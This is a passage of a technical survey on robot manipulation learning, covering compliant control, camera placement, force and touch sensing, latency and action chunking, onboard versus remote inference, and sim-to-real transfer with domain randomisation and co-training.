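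The gripper and the object in it also block the view. As a plug nears its socket, its body hides the holes from the wrist camera, just when the policy needs that view to align the two. Cameras can miss the start of a slip because the sideways strain on the fingertips often increases before the object visibly moves.

Information beyond the camera images can distinguish states that look alike. If a gripper lags behind its target, it has probably hit something, and a policy could work this out from the joint angles. In *CW-WAM* (2026), a world-action model that also uses contact forces, a longer memory of past forces raised peg insertion from 7 to 14 successes in 20 attempts.

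### Arms that give way

*Compliant control* makes a robot arm yield when something pushes against it. An arm that is equally soft in every direction is inaccurate, so Kim and colleagues' model, CompVLA, sets the stiffness separately for each direction and changes it during the task. To wipe a whiteboard, the arm should be stiff along the board and soft perpendicular to it. It must also press on the board, so the model sets the arm's target position slightly behind the surface. At a stiffness of 250 newtons per metre, a target 20 millimetres behind the board gives a force of 5 newtons.

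CompVLA is based on π0. Kim and colleagues compared it with an ordinary π0 that moved at a fixed high stiffness. Each figure is the percentage of 60 attempts that succeeded, except in the first row, which gives the percentage of letters erased.

| Task | π0, fixed high stiffness | CompVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a whiteboard | 17.8 | 92.9 |
| Tip a box over its edge | 31.7 | 73.3 |
| Press the button of a cup dispenser | 45.0 | 35.0 |
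| Average | 31.5 | 67.1 |

The policies without variable stiffness tended to lose contact with the box or press so hard on the board that the arm's safety stop ended the attempt. Compliance did not help with the dispenser because CompVLA often missed the small button.

A general-purpose model needs compliance even more, because it takes seconds to choose a command and contact can change within tens of milliseconds. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra camera images and force readings, and on one of their two arms touch readings as well. Their controller splits each movement into small steps. Before each step, it checks the force and cancels any part of the movement that would push further past a limit. With this set-up, GPT-6 Astra fully inserted 15 kinds of connector in 136 of 150 attempts, taking more than six minutes on average. (It had failed all eleven plug insertions in *Has GPT-6-Astra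 Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, though with different set-ups.)

In simulation, removing the compliance and the force limit cut successful peg insertions from 8 in 10 to none. Excessive force counted as a failure in this comparison, so the peg may still have gone in on some attempts. The same change raised average peak force across four contact tasks from 9.7 to 28.6 newtons. When Shan and colleagues kept the compliance and only hid the force readings from GPT-6 Astra, the model still succeeded 7 times. All seven successes relied on a forced final push, whereas with the readings the model usually got the peg in while correcting its alignment.

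### Wrist cameras and moving cameras

A camera on the wrist gives a close view of whatever the gripper is approaching. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps a real two-armed robot by training policies on the same demonstrations with different cameras. Average success over seven tasks was 52% with wrist cameras and 27% without. But the advantage nearly disappeared on two tasks, putting a straw in a cup and a lid on a pot, because the held object blocked the wrist cameras' view.

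Some policies gain little from a wrist camera. The policy in *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) already focuses on the parts of the main image around the planned movement, and adding a wrist camera raised its average success only from 82.5% to 83.4%. On one pick-and-place task, the extra camera lowered success from 86.7% to 71.7%.

Another option is to move the camera for a better view. *TAVIS* (2026) compares fixed cameras with ones on a movable robot head. On one picking task, with wrist cameras also in use, a small diffusion-based policy succeeded in 33.3% of attempts with a fixed camera and 47.9% with a moving one. Without wrist cameras, the figures were 19.8% and 49.0%, so the moving camera made up for the missing wrist views.

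Hari and colleagues get a similar effect from a stationary stereo camera. Their software turns a virtual pair of eyes towards one object at a time and processes the centre of that view in more detail. It learns where to look by trial and error, with a reward for views that help the policy predict the demonstrator's movements. On the straw and lid tasks, this policy succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 22% for the one with wrist cameras.

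GPT-6 Astra was controlling a two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase, but the wrist camera above the stem could not see the opening. Although the model had not been trained to move a camera, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. On a one-armed robot, it dropped the flower beside the vase. According to the same study, demonstrations rarely contain such camera movements because the operator usually watches the scene directly.

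### Adding force and touch

A force sensor at the wrist measures the push and twist on the whole gripper. Tactile sensors on the fingertips give more local information, often with a small camera that records how a soft gel deforms. The materials for the sensors in *VecTile* (2026) cost less than $4 per surface. During one plug insertion, these sensors detected the twist when the longer earth pin touched first.

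The gains vary widely. *ContactDP* (2026) tests three tight connectors, *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) tests four contact tasks, and *TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests six simulated contact tasks. The table compares their success rates, in percent, with those from Parés-Morlans and colleagues, who also rebuilt two earlier force-sensing designs, ForceVLA and TA-VLA, on π0.5.

| Test | Without force or touch | With it |
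|---|---|---|
| ContactDP, force | 40.0–70.4 | 87.4–93.2 |
| ContactDP, force and touch | 40.0–70.4 | 95.8–100 |
| Li and colleagues, touch | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| ForeTac-VLA, touch as a plain extra input | 58.75 | 68.75 |
| ForceVLA design, force | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| TA-VLA design, torque | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| Parés-Morlans and colleagues' own design, force | 56.0 | 66.0 |

Both versions in the last row use the improved noise schedule, so the ten-point difference comes from force sensing alone. Most of that difference came from the key and a button that locks when pressed hard enough. Force sensing made no difference for the USB connector.

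Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the disappointing cases. Much of what a touch sensor registers is predictable, because the gel always deforms when the gripper closes on something. They separate out the part that isn't:

$$\nu = \Delta X - \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta X \mid X, o, a\right].$$

Here $X$ is the current touch reading, $\Delta X$ the change over the next few steps, $o$ the camera images over that period and $a$ the actions. The remainder $\nu$ contains events such as the start of a slip. During training, the policy must predict a compressed version of $\nu$ from its current inputs, which forces it to detect early signs of such events in the touch readings.

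They also switched off the touch input at test time. Their own policy's success at lifting a can fell from 88% to zero, but some other touch-equipped policies did about as well as before, so they evidently made little use of touch. Parés-Morlans and colleagues trained and tested policies with random noise in place of the force readings. Their design's success with the key fell from 60% to 5%, while the TA-VLA design showed no significant loss. A robot may therefore have a force sensor that its policy ignores, just as a policy can ignore its instructions.

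### Cloth, liquids and fragile objects

Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but a towel needs many more. A grid of 20 by 20 points, each with three coordinates, takes 1,200 numbers, and most of those points are hidden when the towel is crumpled. Handling thin cloth also brings the gripper close to the table, and on one of the arms that GPT-6 Astra controlled, touching the table triggered a protective stop.

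Points in a liquid change neighbours as it flows. The shape of the liquid's surface depends on the container and how fast the container moves, and an opaque cup hides how full it is.

Cameras don't directly show how close a fragile object is to breaking. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) estimates grip force from images. The policy generates 32 possible actions with a predicted force for each, and a search chooses among them. This raised success at picking berries from 0% to 73.3% and at grasping drinks cans from 46.7% to 86.7%, compared with taking one action at random from the same policy.

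### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla would not get dexterous humanoid robots by training them on videos of people's hands. He wrote that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text by building on existing technology for recording and transmitting them in a form people could understand. No comparable technology exists for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of the hand records nothing they sense.

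Brooks also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The experiment shows how much touch contributes to speed and reliability. But she still lit the match, using her eyes, the remaining feeling in her hand and skills she had learned with touch.

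Some robots have since done delicate work without touch sensors, so precise handling doesn't always require touch. Hari and colleagues' robot, with its single stereo camera, capped a marker, put it in a pouch and zipped the pouch in 17 of 25 attempts. The berry-picking results show that images can also provide a useful estimate of grip force.

π\*0.6's success with laundry is weaker evidence against Brooks. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had already pointed out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. Tight connectors are a harder test, and there ContactDP's results favour Brooks.

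Touch data may matter more when training a policy than when running it. *UniTacVLA* (2026) reports competitive results from a model that trained with touch data and then ran without it. CompVLA likewise needed force measurements only to prepare its training data. Both results fit Brooks's point that video alone is the wrong data, but they don't imply that every working robot needs touch-sensitive fingertips.

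Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a March 2025 remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called the gap "a few-years-away problem". The experiments above can't settle that disagreement because most of them used simple grippers and demonstrations recorded on robots, while Brooks was writing about humanoid hands trained on video of people.

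## Acting on time

Every camera image and force reading is slightly old by the time a robot acts on it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can wait for the next word, but a cup that slides off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.39 seconds. A robot that needs 0.3 seconds to respond starts to move when the cup has fallen 44 centimetres.

*Latency* is the time between taking an image and having the resulting actions ready, including any network delay. The *control rate* is the number of commands per second that the policy sends to the robot. *Reaction time* is the time between an event in the scene and the robot's first movement in response. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second with a latency of 0.3 seconds travels $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ metres before it can respond to an image. At 50 commands per second, the robot needs a new command every $1/50$ of a second, or 20 milliseconds.

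Large models miss that deadline by a wide margin. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) timed π0.5 on a powerful desktop graphics card, connected by cable to the robot's own computer. The table gives the average times, rounded, in milliseconds.

| Part of the latency | Stationary robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 97 | 97 |
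| Network | 7 | 21 |
| Shrinking the images | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 109 | 139 |

The mobile robot carried a small portable computer, which took longer to prepare the images. Even the stationary robot needed more than five command intervals to produce one answer.

### Predict, execute, predict again

Action chunks give the robot a series of actions to execute between model outputs. Physical Intelligence uses chunks of 50 actions, enough for one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot takes an image, waits for a chunk, executes some or all of it, then stops and takes another image.

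Suppose the latency is 0.1 seconds and the robot executes 25 actions from each chunk. If the cup starts to fall just after the robot captures an image, the robot waits 0.1 seconds for a chunk based on that image, then spends 0.5 seconds executing it and another 0.1 seconds computing the next one. Its reaction time is 0.7 seconds, although it receives a command every 20 milliseconds while it moves. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of actions.

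| Actions executed per chunk | Longest reaction time | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 s | 9% |
| 25 | 0.7 s | 17% |
| 5 | 0.3 s | 50% |

Long chunks give smooth movement and limit the growth of errors, but the robot can't respond to new observations while it executes them. It can react sooner with short chunks, but then it constantly stops. These pauses also make the arm move differently than in the demonstrations, which is another form of distribution shift. Tang, Sun and colleagues note in *VLASH* that developers often speed up their demo videos by 5 to 10 times to make the robots look smooth.

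*Asynchronous inference* removes the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, but the new chunk is partly out of date when it arrives. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the model predicts actions 5 to 16 from an image taken at step 5. The computation takes four steps, so the robot skips actions 5 to 8 and executes actions 9 to 16. Without the delay, it would have executed actions 5 to 12 and discarded the last four, which are furthest in time from the image and are the hardest to predict.

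Switching from one chunk to the next also causes problems. If the old chunk moves the arm around the left of a mug and the new one moves it around the right, the arm jerks sideways at the switch. Temporal ensembling, which averages the two chunks, makes the change gentler but can steer the arm into the mug.

### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It treats the problem like filling in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. With the settings from their robot tests, where a chunk has 50 actions and the delay is about six steps, it works as follows:

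1. After the robot has executed 25 actions since the last computation began, the software takes the latest image and starts computing a new chunk. The old chunk still has 25 actions left.
2. The software estimates the delay from the longest of the last ten delays, here six steps. The robot will execute the next six old actions whatever the model produces.
3. The method freezes those six actions as the start of the new chunk.
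4. The next 19 actions also have counterparts in the old chunk, but there is still time to change them. The method pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less.
5. The last 25 actions have no counterpart, so the model generates them freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from its seventh action.

For the 19 actions in step 4, the strength of the pull is

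$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-k-i}{H-k-d+1},$$

where $H = 50$ is the length of the chunk, $k = 25$ the number of actions executed between computations, $d = 6$ the delay and $i$ the position in the chunk, counted from 0. The weight is 0.88 for the first of these actions, 0.19 for the tenth and almost zero for the last. Frozen actions have a weight of 1 and free ones a weight of 0.

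The weights act during flow matching. At each step, the method estimates the finished chunk from the partly denoised one, $\hat{A} = A_s + (1-s)\,v$, and corrects the predicted direction $v$:

$$v' = v + g\,(Y - \hat{A})^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat{A}}{\partial A_s}.$$

Here $Y$ contains the remaining actions of the old chunk, so the bracket measures how far the new plan departs from the old one. The derivative shows how to change the partly denoised chunk to reduce that difference. The factor $g$ scales this correction and is capped at 5 because larger corrections made the chunks unstable. The method requires no retraining, but computing the derivative raises the model's share of the latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

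Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry. They ran 480 attempts, some with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency, and measured how much of each task the robot completed per unit of time. Neither added delay slowed the robot with real-time chunking, but the robot that stopped between chunks got steadily slower as the delay increased. With temporal ensembling, the added delays made the arms oscillate so violently that their protective stops triggered. Real-time chunking's advantage over stopping was statistically significant only with added delay.

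Eliminating the pauses explains only part of the gain. Real-time chunking was faster even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. It also did clearly better at lighting the candle, the only task that allowed no second try.

Removing the pauses also shortens the reaction time slightly. New images cannot affect the frozen actions, and the robot takes in a new image only every 25 steps, so its longest reaction time is about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 for the robot that stops between chunks. With the largest added delay, these times rise to about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds. The added delay did not worsen the results, which suggests that these tasks rarely needed a quick reaction. The simulated tasks, which included throwing, catching and balancing, needed quicker reactions, and real-time chunking also beat the alternatives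 there.

### Practising with delay

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved this work into training in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. For each training example, they pick a random delay, give the model that many correct actions without noise, and train it to generate only the rest. The model learns to continue a movement already under way, so the robot no longer needs the compute-heavy correction.

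On a remote server, this reduced latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The trained version made espresso and built boxes about as successfully and quickly as the original method, and both were faster than stopping between chunks. In simulation, the trained version did better at delays of two or more steps. Its drawbacks are that developers must choose the range of delays in advance (up to 200 milliseconds here) and that it uses only the frozen actions, without the gradual pull of step 4. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) also builds that gradual pull into training.

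Both versions work less well when delays are longer. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares them with two other methods. VLASH, developed by Tang and colleagues, adds the scheduled actions to the arm's current position to predict where the arm will be when the new chunk starts, and gives that position to the policy. A2C2 adds a small network that uses the newest image at every control step to adjust the next scheduled action. The table gives approximate success rates (%) on LIBERO with SmolVLA as the policy.

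| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chunks without adjustment | 61 | 10–12 |
| Real-time chunking | 75 | 20 |
| Training-time version, delays up to 8 steps | 60 | 25 |
| VLASH, delays up to 16 steps | 57–61 | 56 |
| A2C2 | 70 | 58 |

Agouzoul's version of VLASH received the arm's true future position from the recordings, so its result is an upper bound. A2C2's result is more convincing. Its small network took 7 milliseconds on a graphics card that needed 405 milliseconds to produce a whole chunk, so it can respond within a single 20-millisecond interval, which no method of joining chunks can do.

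Real-time chunking's collapse here is hard to reconcile with its steady performance on real robots, where the largest delay was about 16 steps. The policies differed, and most of the real tasks allowed repeated attempts, so the robot could recover from a stale action. Agouzoul also kept the delay constant during each test, whereas real delays vary. If a delay is longer than the previous ten, real-time chunking will have frozen too few actions, and the robot may jerk again when it switches to the next chunk.

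Two newer methods address the staleness directly. *FutureRTC* (2026) trains an add-on to predict what the robot will observe when the chunk takes effect. *RAVEL* (2026) keeps a queue of partly denoised actions. At each control step, it performs one denoising step, releases the first action and adds a new noisy one at the end, so fresh observations can influence actions already in the queue.

### A model at the other end of a network

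A robot can use a much larger computer if the computer doesn't have to travel with it. The robot sends images to a server and receives chunks of actions in return. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports a round trip of under 100 milliseconds for SmolVLA over a local network. The table gives Agouzoul's figures for π0, based on calculations in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), with the distance an arm would cover at 0.5 metres per second.

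| Where the model runs | Latency | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on the robot (Nvidia Jetson Thor) | 53 ms | 2.6 cm |
| Desktop graphics card, no network | 31 ms | 1.6 cm |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0.4 cm |
| Nearby server over 5G | 28 ms | 1.4 cm |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73 ms | 3.7 cm |
| Distant server over 4G and a slow connection | 273 ms | 13.7 cm |

These estimates are optimistic. On the desktop card in the second row, π0 spends 46 milliseconds processing its inputs before it starts generating actions, according to Black, Galliker and Levine. The ranking still shows that a fast server nearby can be faster than a computer on the robot, though a poor connection can cancel the advantage.

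A 2026 thesis from Gothenburg, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, ran π0.5 and SmolVLA on a remote cluster to control a low-cost SO-101 arm. The robot sometimes executed stale action chunks, sometimes finished one chunk and had to wait for the next, and sometimes had already left the state that the new chunk assumed. Whether the network or the graphics processor caused most of the delay depended on the image cropping and the real-time chunking settings.

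Stale actions matter most after a failed grasp. If the fingers close on nothing, the queue still holds the commands to lift and carry the missing object. The thesis adds a monitor that compares the intended gripper movement with the gripper's position and motor load. When these don't match, the monitor empties the queue, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk. In tests where a person followed a script to interfere and force empty grasps, the monitor raised success from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. The interference caused the failure that the monitor detects, so the gains in ordinary use are likely to be smaller.

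A lost connection is worse than a slow one. If the connection drops just after a robot switches to the seventh action of a 50-action chunk, the robot has commands for another 0.9 seconds. When those run out, an arm on a table can hold its position, but a robot in mid-stride would fall over.

### What fits on the robot

Running the model on the robot avoids this problem, but the robot's memory speed then limits how fast the model can act. The processor must read the model's parameters from memory to produce a chunk. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* puts the Jetson Thor's memory speed at 270 gigabytes per second, against 8,000 for a data-centre chip. At two bytes per parameter, π0's 3-billion-parameter vision-language model takes up 6 gigabytes, and reading it once takes 22 milliseconds. The 300-million-parameter action expert takes up only 0.6 gigabytes, but the processor reads it ten times, once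 for each denoising step, taking another 22 milliseconds. Reading accounts for 44 of the estimated 53 milliseconds needed to produce a chunk, so a chip that calculates faster would help little unless its memory were faster too.

Older boards have even less computing capacity. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates that running π0.5 at ten predictions a second would far exceed the capacity of a Jetson AGX Orin. Power is another constraint. The Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to *VLA-HWBench* (2026), and on a mobile robot that power comes from the battery.

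Developers respond by shrinking the model or splitting the work between remote and onboard models. Nvidia's GR00T 2, a world-action model announced in November 2026, has a Turbo version with about 2 billion parameters for use on the robot. Jim Fan, who co-leads the team behind it, argued that robots still need a fast local model that works without a remote connection, according to 网易's *英伟达发布机器人基模GR00T 2，12月开源，Jim Fan：机器人要有自己的System 1* (2026). *VLA-ULAP* (2026) alternates between a remote VLA and a tiny action predictor on a $249 onboard computer.

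### A slow model and a fast one

Many developers now divide control between a large model that interprets the scene and a smaller one that moves the robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a current example with three layers for a humanoid robot:

| Layer | What it does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets language and the scene, and sets goals | Slow; 7–9 times a second in the 2025 version |
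| System 1 | Turns camera, touch and joint readings into targets for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Keeps balance and tracks the targets, with a network of 10 million parameters | 1,000 times a second |

The rate for the 2025 version comes from *Figure Helix*, an online profile. If System 2 still runs about eight times a second, System 1 issues about 25 sets of joint targets for each new goal, and System 0 issues five commands for each set. System 1 has its own camera input, so the hand can follow a sliding cup without waiting for System 2. Figure demonstrated the system with a four-minute dishwasher task but reported no success rates.

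The split matters even more when the slow layer is a general-purpose model, which can take minutes or hours over a task. At a robotics conference in November 2026, Hang Zhao of Tsinghua University presented a test in simulated kitchens with 50 seconds per task. 邓 (2026), in *CoRL 2026 青年最高荣誉唯一华人得主清华赵行*, reports that a frontier model choosing every movement itself succeeded in more than 60% of attempts when its thinking time did not count, and in 15% when it did. Zhao said that slow models were not an obstacle if they used small trained skills to carry out the movements, calling on them about four times per attempt. Zhao is also chief technology officer of a company that builds fast robot models and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the time limit can explain the drop in success without any bias on Zhao's part.

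Some of the slow layer's work may be unnecessary. Zhao's company has a VLA that can switch its written reasoning on or off, and on 90% of tasks the success rate was the same either way. The model ran twice as fast without the reasoning, which helped only on long tasks.

A fast layer can also pursue the wrong goal. If the cup has rolled under the table, System 1 may keep reaching for it until System 2 issues a new goal. Zhao argues that most current systems send goals and movements down through the layers but send almost no feedback up, such as contact forces, progress or a measure of confidence. The slow model must then detect a failed grasp from its next image.

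## Training in simulation and moving to the real world

A robot can learn from missed grasps and late reactions if it gets enough practice. On a physical arm, each attempt takes time and may break something, and a person has to reset the scene afterward. In a simulator, software computes how the robot and the objects move, so a dropped cup does no damage and nobody has to pick it up. One graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 of them gather a year of practice in just over two hours.

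The policy must then work on a real robot, where the same command can have a different result. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, expresses the difference as

$$x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e), \qquad x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u_t$ the command, and $e$ the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction. The notes call this mismatch the *sim-to-real gap*. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call it the reality gap and distinguish it from the *performance gap*, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the average score of the same policy $\pi$ in each world. The performance gap can be small even in a crude simulator if the policy is insensitive to whatever the simulator gets wrong.

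### Where simulators depart from reality

The table lists common differences from Aljalbout and colleagues' survey.

| | In a typical simulator | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects touch at a few points and follow a simple friction rule | Surfaces deform, and friction changes with sliding speed |
| Motors | Full torque arrives at once | Torque arrives late and drops when the battery is low |
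| Gears | No play | The gears turn slightly before they engage |
| Cameras | Clean images, perhaps with uniform random noise | Lens distortion, glare, and noise that varies with light and motion |
| Materials | Simplified shapes with estimated weights | Objects bend, wear and have uneven surfaces |
| Rooms | Tidy layouts from a limited library | Clutter and irregular details |
| Communication | Instant and complete | Delays, lost messages and safety stops |

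Small differences between a simulated robot and the real one can cause errors larger than a task allows. If a shoulder joint has 0.2 degrees of play, a gripper 70 centimetres away can be off by 2.4 millimetres, nearly five times the clearance of the plug described earlier. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), policies for robot hands also often fail to learn to use touch in simulation.

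Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful because it searches for any movement that scores highly, including those that work only because of an error. For example, the pins of the same plug should stop on the face of the socket when they are 0.6 millimetres off to one side. But a simple simulator might update 500 times a second, let objects overlap briefly and then separate them by the shortest route.

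If the plug comes down at 2 centimetres per second, the pins sink 0.04 millimetres into the plastic between updates. The shortest way out is up, so the plug stops, as it should. At 10 centimetres per second, the pins sink 0.2 millimetres. They overlap the edge of the hole by only 0.1 millimetres sideways, so the shortest way out is sideways, and the simulator moves the pins into the hole, correcting the robot's alignment.

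A policy that happens to try both speeds will learn to jab the plug at the socket. It may succeed on nearly every simulated attempt, but on a real socket it will only press the pins harder against the plastic. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies".

### Measuring the real robot

The obvious remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In *system identification*, developers send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, record both sets of joint positions $q$, and look for the settings that bring them closest together:

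$$e^* = \arg\min_e \sum_t \left\| q^{\text{real}}_t - q^{\text{sim}}_t(e) \right\|^2 .$$

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used this method on a five-fingered robot hand. In OpenAI's first simulation, the two outer joints of each finger always bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand, the inner of the two bent first. No settings could reproduce that, so the team added a virtual tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger before fitting the settings.

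When nobody knows what the simulator lacks, developers can train a network to predict the remaining difference between simulated and real movements. They can also avoid things that are hard to simulate, for example by using depth images instead of colour images. But measurements of a robot go out of date when parts wear or someone changes the hardware. A policy from an earlier OpenAI project turned a block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row, but averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on their modified robot hand.

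### Training over a range of worlds

*Domain randomisation* accepts that the settings will be wrong and trains the policy on many versions of the world at once. At the start of each attempt, the software draws new settings $e$ from a distribution $P$, and training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, e}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \right] \right].$$

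Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the real world behaves like one of the versions in $P$, the policy has already trained under similar conditions.

Wider ranges can also make a policy grip harder than necessary. The full drinks can from the earlier example needs 3.4 newtons from each finger if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. If training varies the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7, the force needed falls from 5.6 newtons to 2.4. A policy that can't detect how slippery the can is, and is penalized heavily for dropping it, will always press with about 5.6 newtons. A policy with memory can start gently and press harder if the can slips.

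Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy such a memory and automated the choice of ranges:

1. Every physical setting starts at its measured value.
2. The software fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and draws the others at random.
3. If the policy does well there on average, the software moves that edge outwards. If it does badly, the edge moves back in.
4. The policy trains on the whole range while the software keeps testing the edges.

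By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the mass of the Rubik's cube from 36 to 158 grams. The table shows how many target positions in a row the hand reached with a simpler object, a block. The maximum was 50.

| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

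The hand-chosen ranges had worked on the older hardware, and the researchers did not adjust them for the new hand, so the first row understates what careful tuning could achieve. The first policy also did slightly better than the second in simulation, so simulation scores can be a poor guide to real performance.

Randomised images mattered even more. A vision model trained without them misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With them, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

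The cube policy was trained in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years over several months. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the movements. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 movements, and the real hand completed them in 2 of 10 attempts and got at least halfway in 6. In those attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the angles were estimated from camera images instead, the hand never finished and got halfway twice.

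The researchers also found signs that the policy used its memory to learn about its surroundings. After the policy had handled a simulated cube for some time, a small separate network could predict from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Developers can simulate the specific kitchen where the robot will work instead of trying to cover every possible kitchen. Software reconstructs the kitchen's shapes from photographs, estimates how doors and drawers move, assigns weights and friction, and renders the scene from new angles. The physical properties are the least reliable part of the copy, because photographs reveal little about them. Aljalbout and colleagues say that methods for inferring moving parts from video still fall well short of reality.

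*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) measured how much it helps to match simulated training data to the real world. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 52% of attempts. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations, with both the scene and the movements based on real data, raised that to 86%. On average, matching the scene added 18 percentage points and matching the movements added 10. Those figures imply that adding simulated data with neither match raised success to only about 58%, so most of the improvement came from matching the simulation to real data.

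Rebuilding scenes by hand would be slow, so several groups are automating it. World Labs, which acquired the simulation firm SceniX in July 2026, describes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) how it plans to turn one physical task into many reusable simulations. *SimVLA* (2026) generates kitchens automatically instead of copying real ones, and trains a model for 35 mobile tasks without remote operators. Coding agents can also set up a simulation and write its reward, for example for a task in which a robot drops a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* that the robot then learns behavior that fits the agent's assumptions about friction and gear play, and someone still has to test those assumptions on hardware.

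### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Mixed training, or *co-training*, asks less of the simulator. It combines the behaviour-cloning losses on the two kinds of data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

In practice, $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. The real data keep the policy suited to the actual robot, while the simulated data can include objects and positions missing from the real data.

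*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested training on simulated and real demonstrations together, using a robot arm and a humanoid. The team had 50 real demonstrations for each of the arm's three tasks and 20 for each of the humanoid's. To produce the simulated demonstrations, software cut a small set of human demonstrations into segments, shifted the segments to fit new object positions and joined them together. This turned 100 recordings into 10,000 for each of the arm's tasks.

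Average success was 45.3% with real data alone. Adding simulated data raised it to 76.8% when that data was made independently of these tasks, 81.1% when the simulations were built to resemble the tasks, and 83.2% when both kinds were used. Part of the gain came from closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rose from 52.4% to 79.8%.

In a test with the humanoid, success was highest, at 95%, when $\alpha$, the share of training samples drawn from simulation, was 99%. Simply pooling the 1,000 simulated and 20 real demonstrations would have given a share of 98%. At values above 99%, success fell to as low as 60%, no better than the 65% for real data alone. Using the wrong camera position in simulation lowered success to 70%.

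*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied one task, pushing a T-shaped block to a target. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) applied mixed training to furniture assembly with two arms. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Study | Real demonstrations | Real data only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 70 |
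| Wei and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Maddukuri and colleagues | 20 or 50 per task | 45 | 83 |
| *FurnitureVLA* | 50 | 73 | 93 |
| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | 100 | 52 | 86 |

Some of these differences rest on few attempts. In the furniture task, the robot succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts instead of 11. With half the real data plus the simulated data, it succeeded 12 times, which is weak evidence that simulation can replace real demonstrations.

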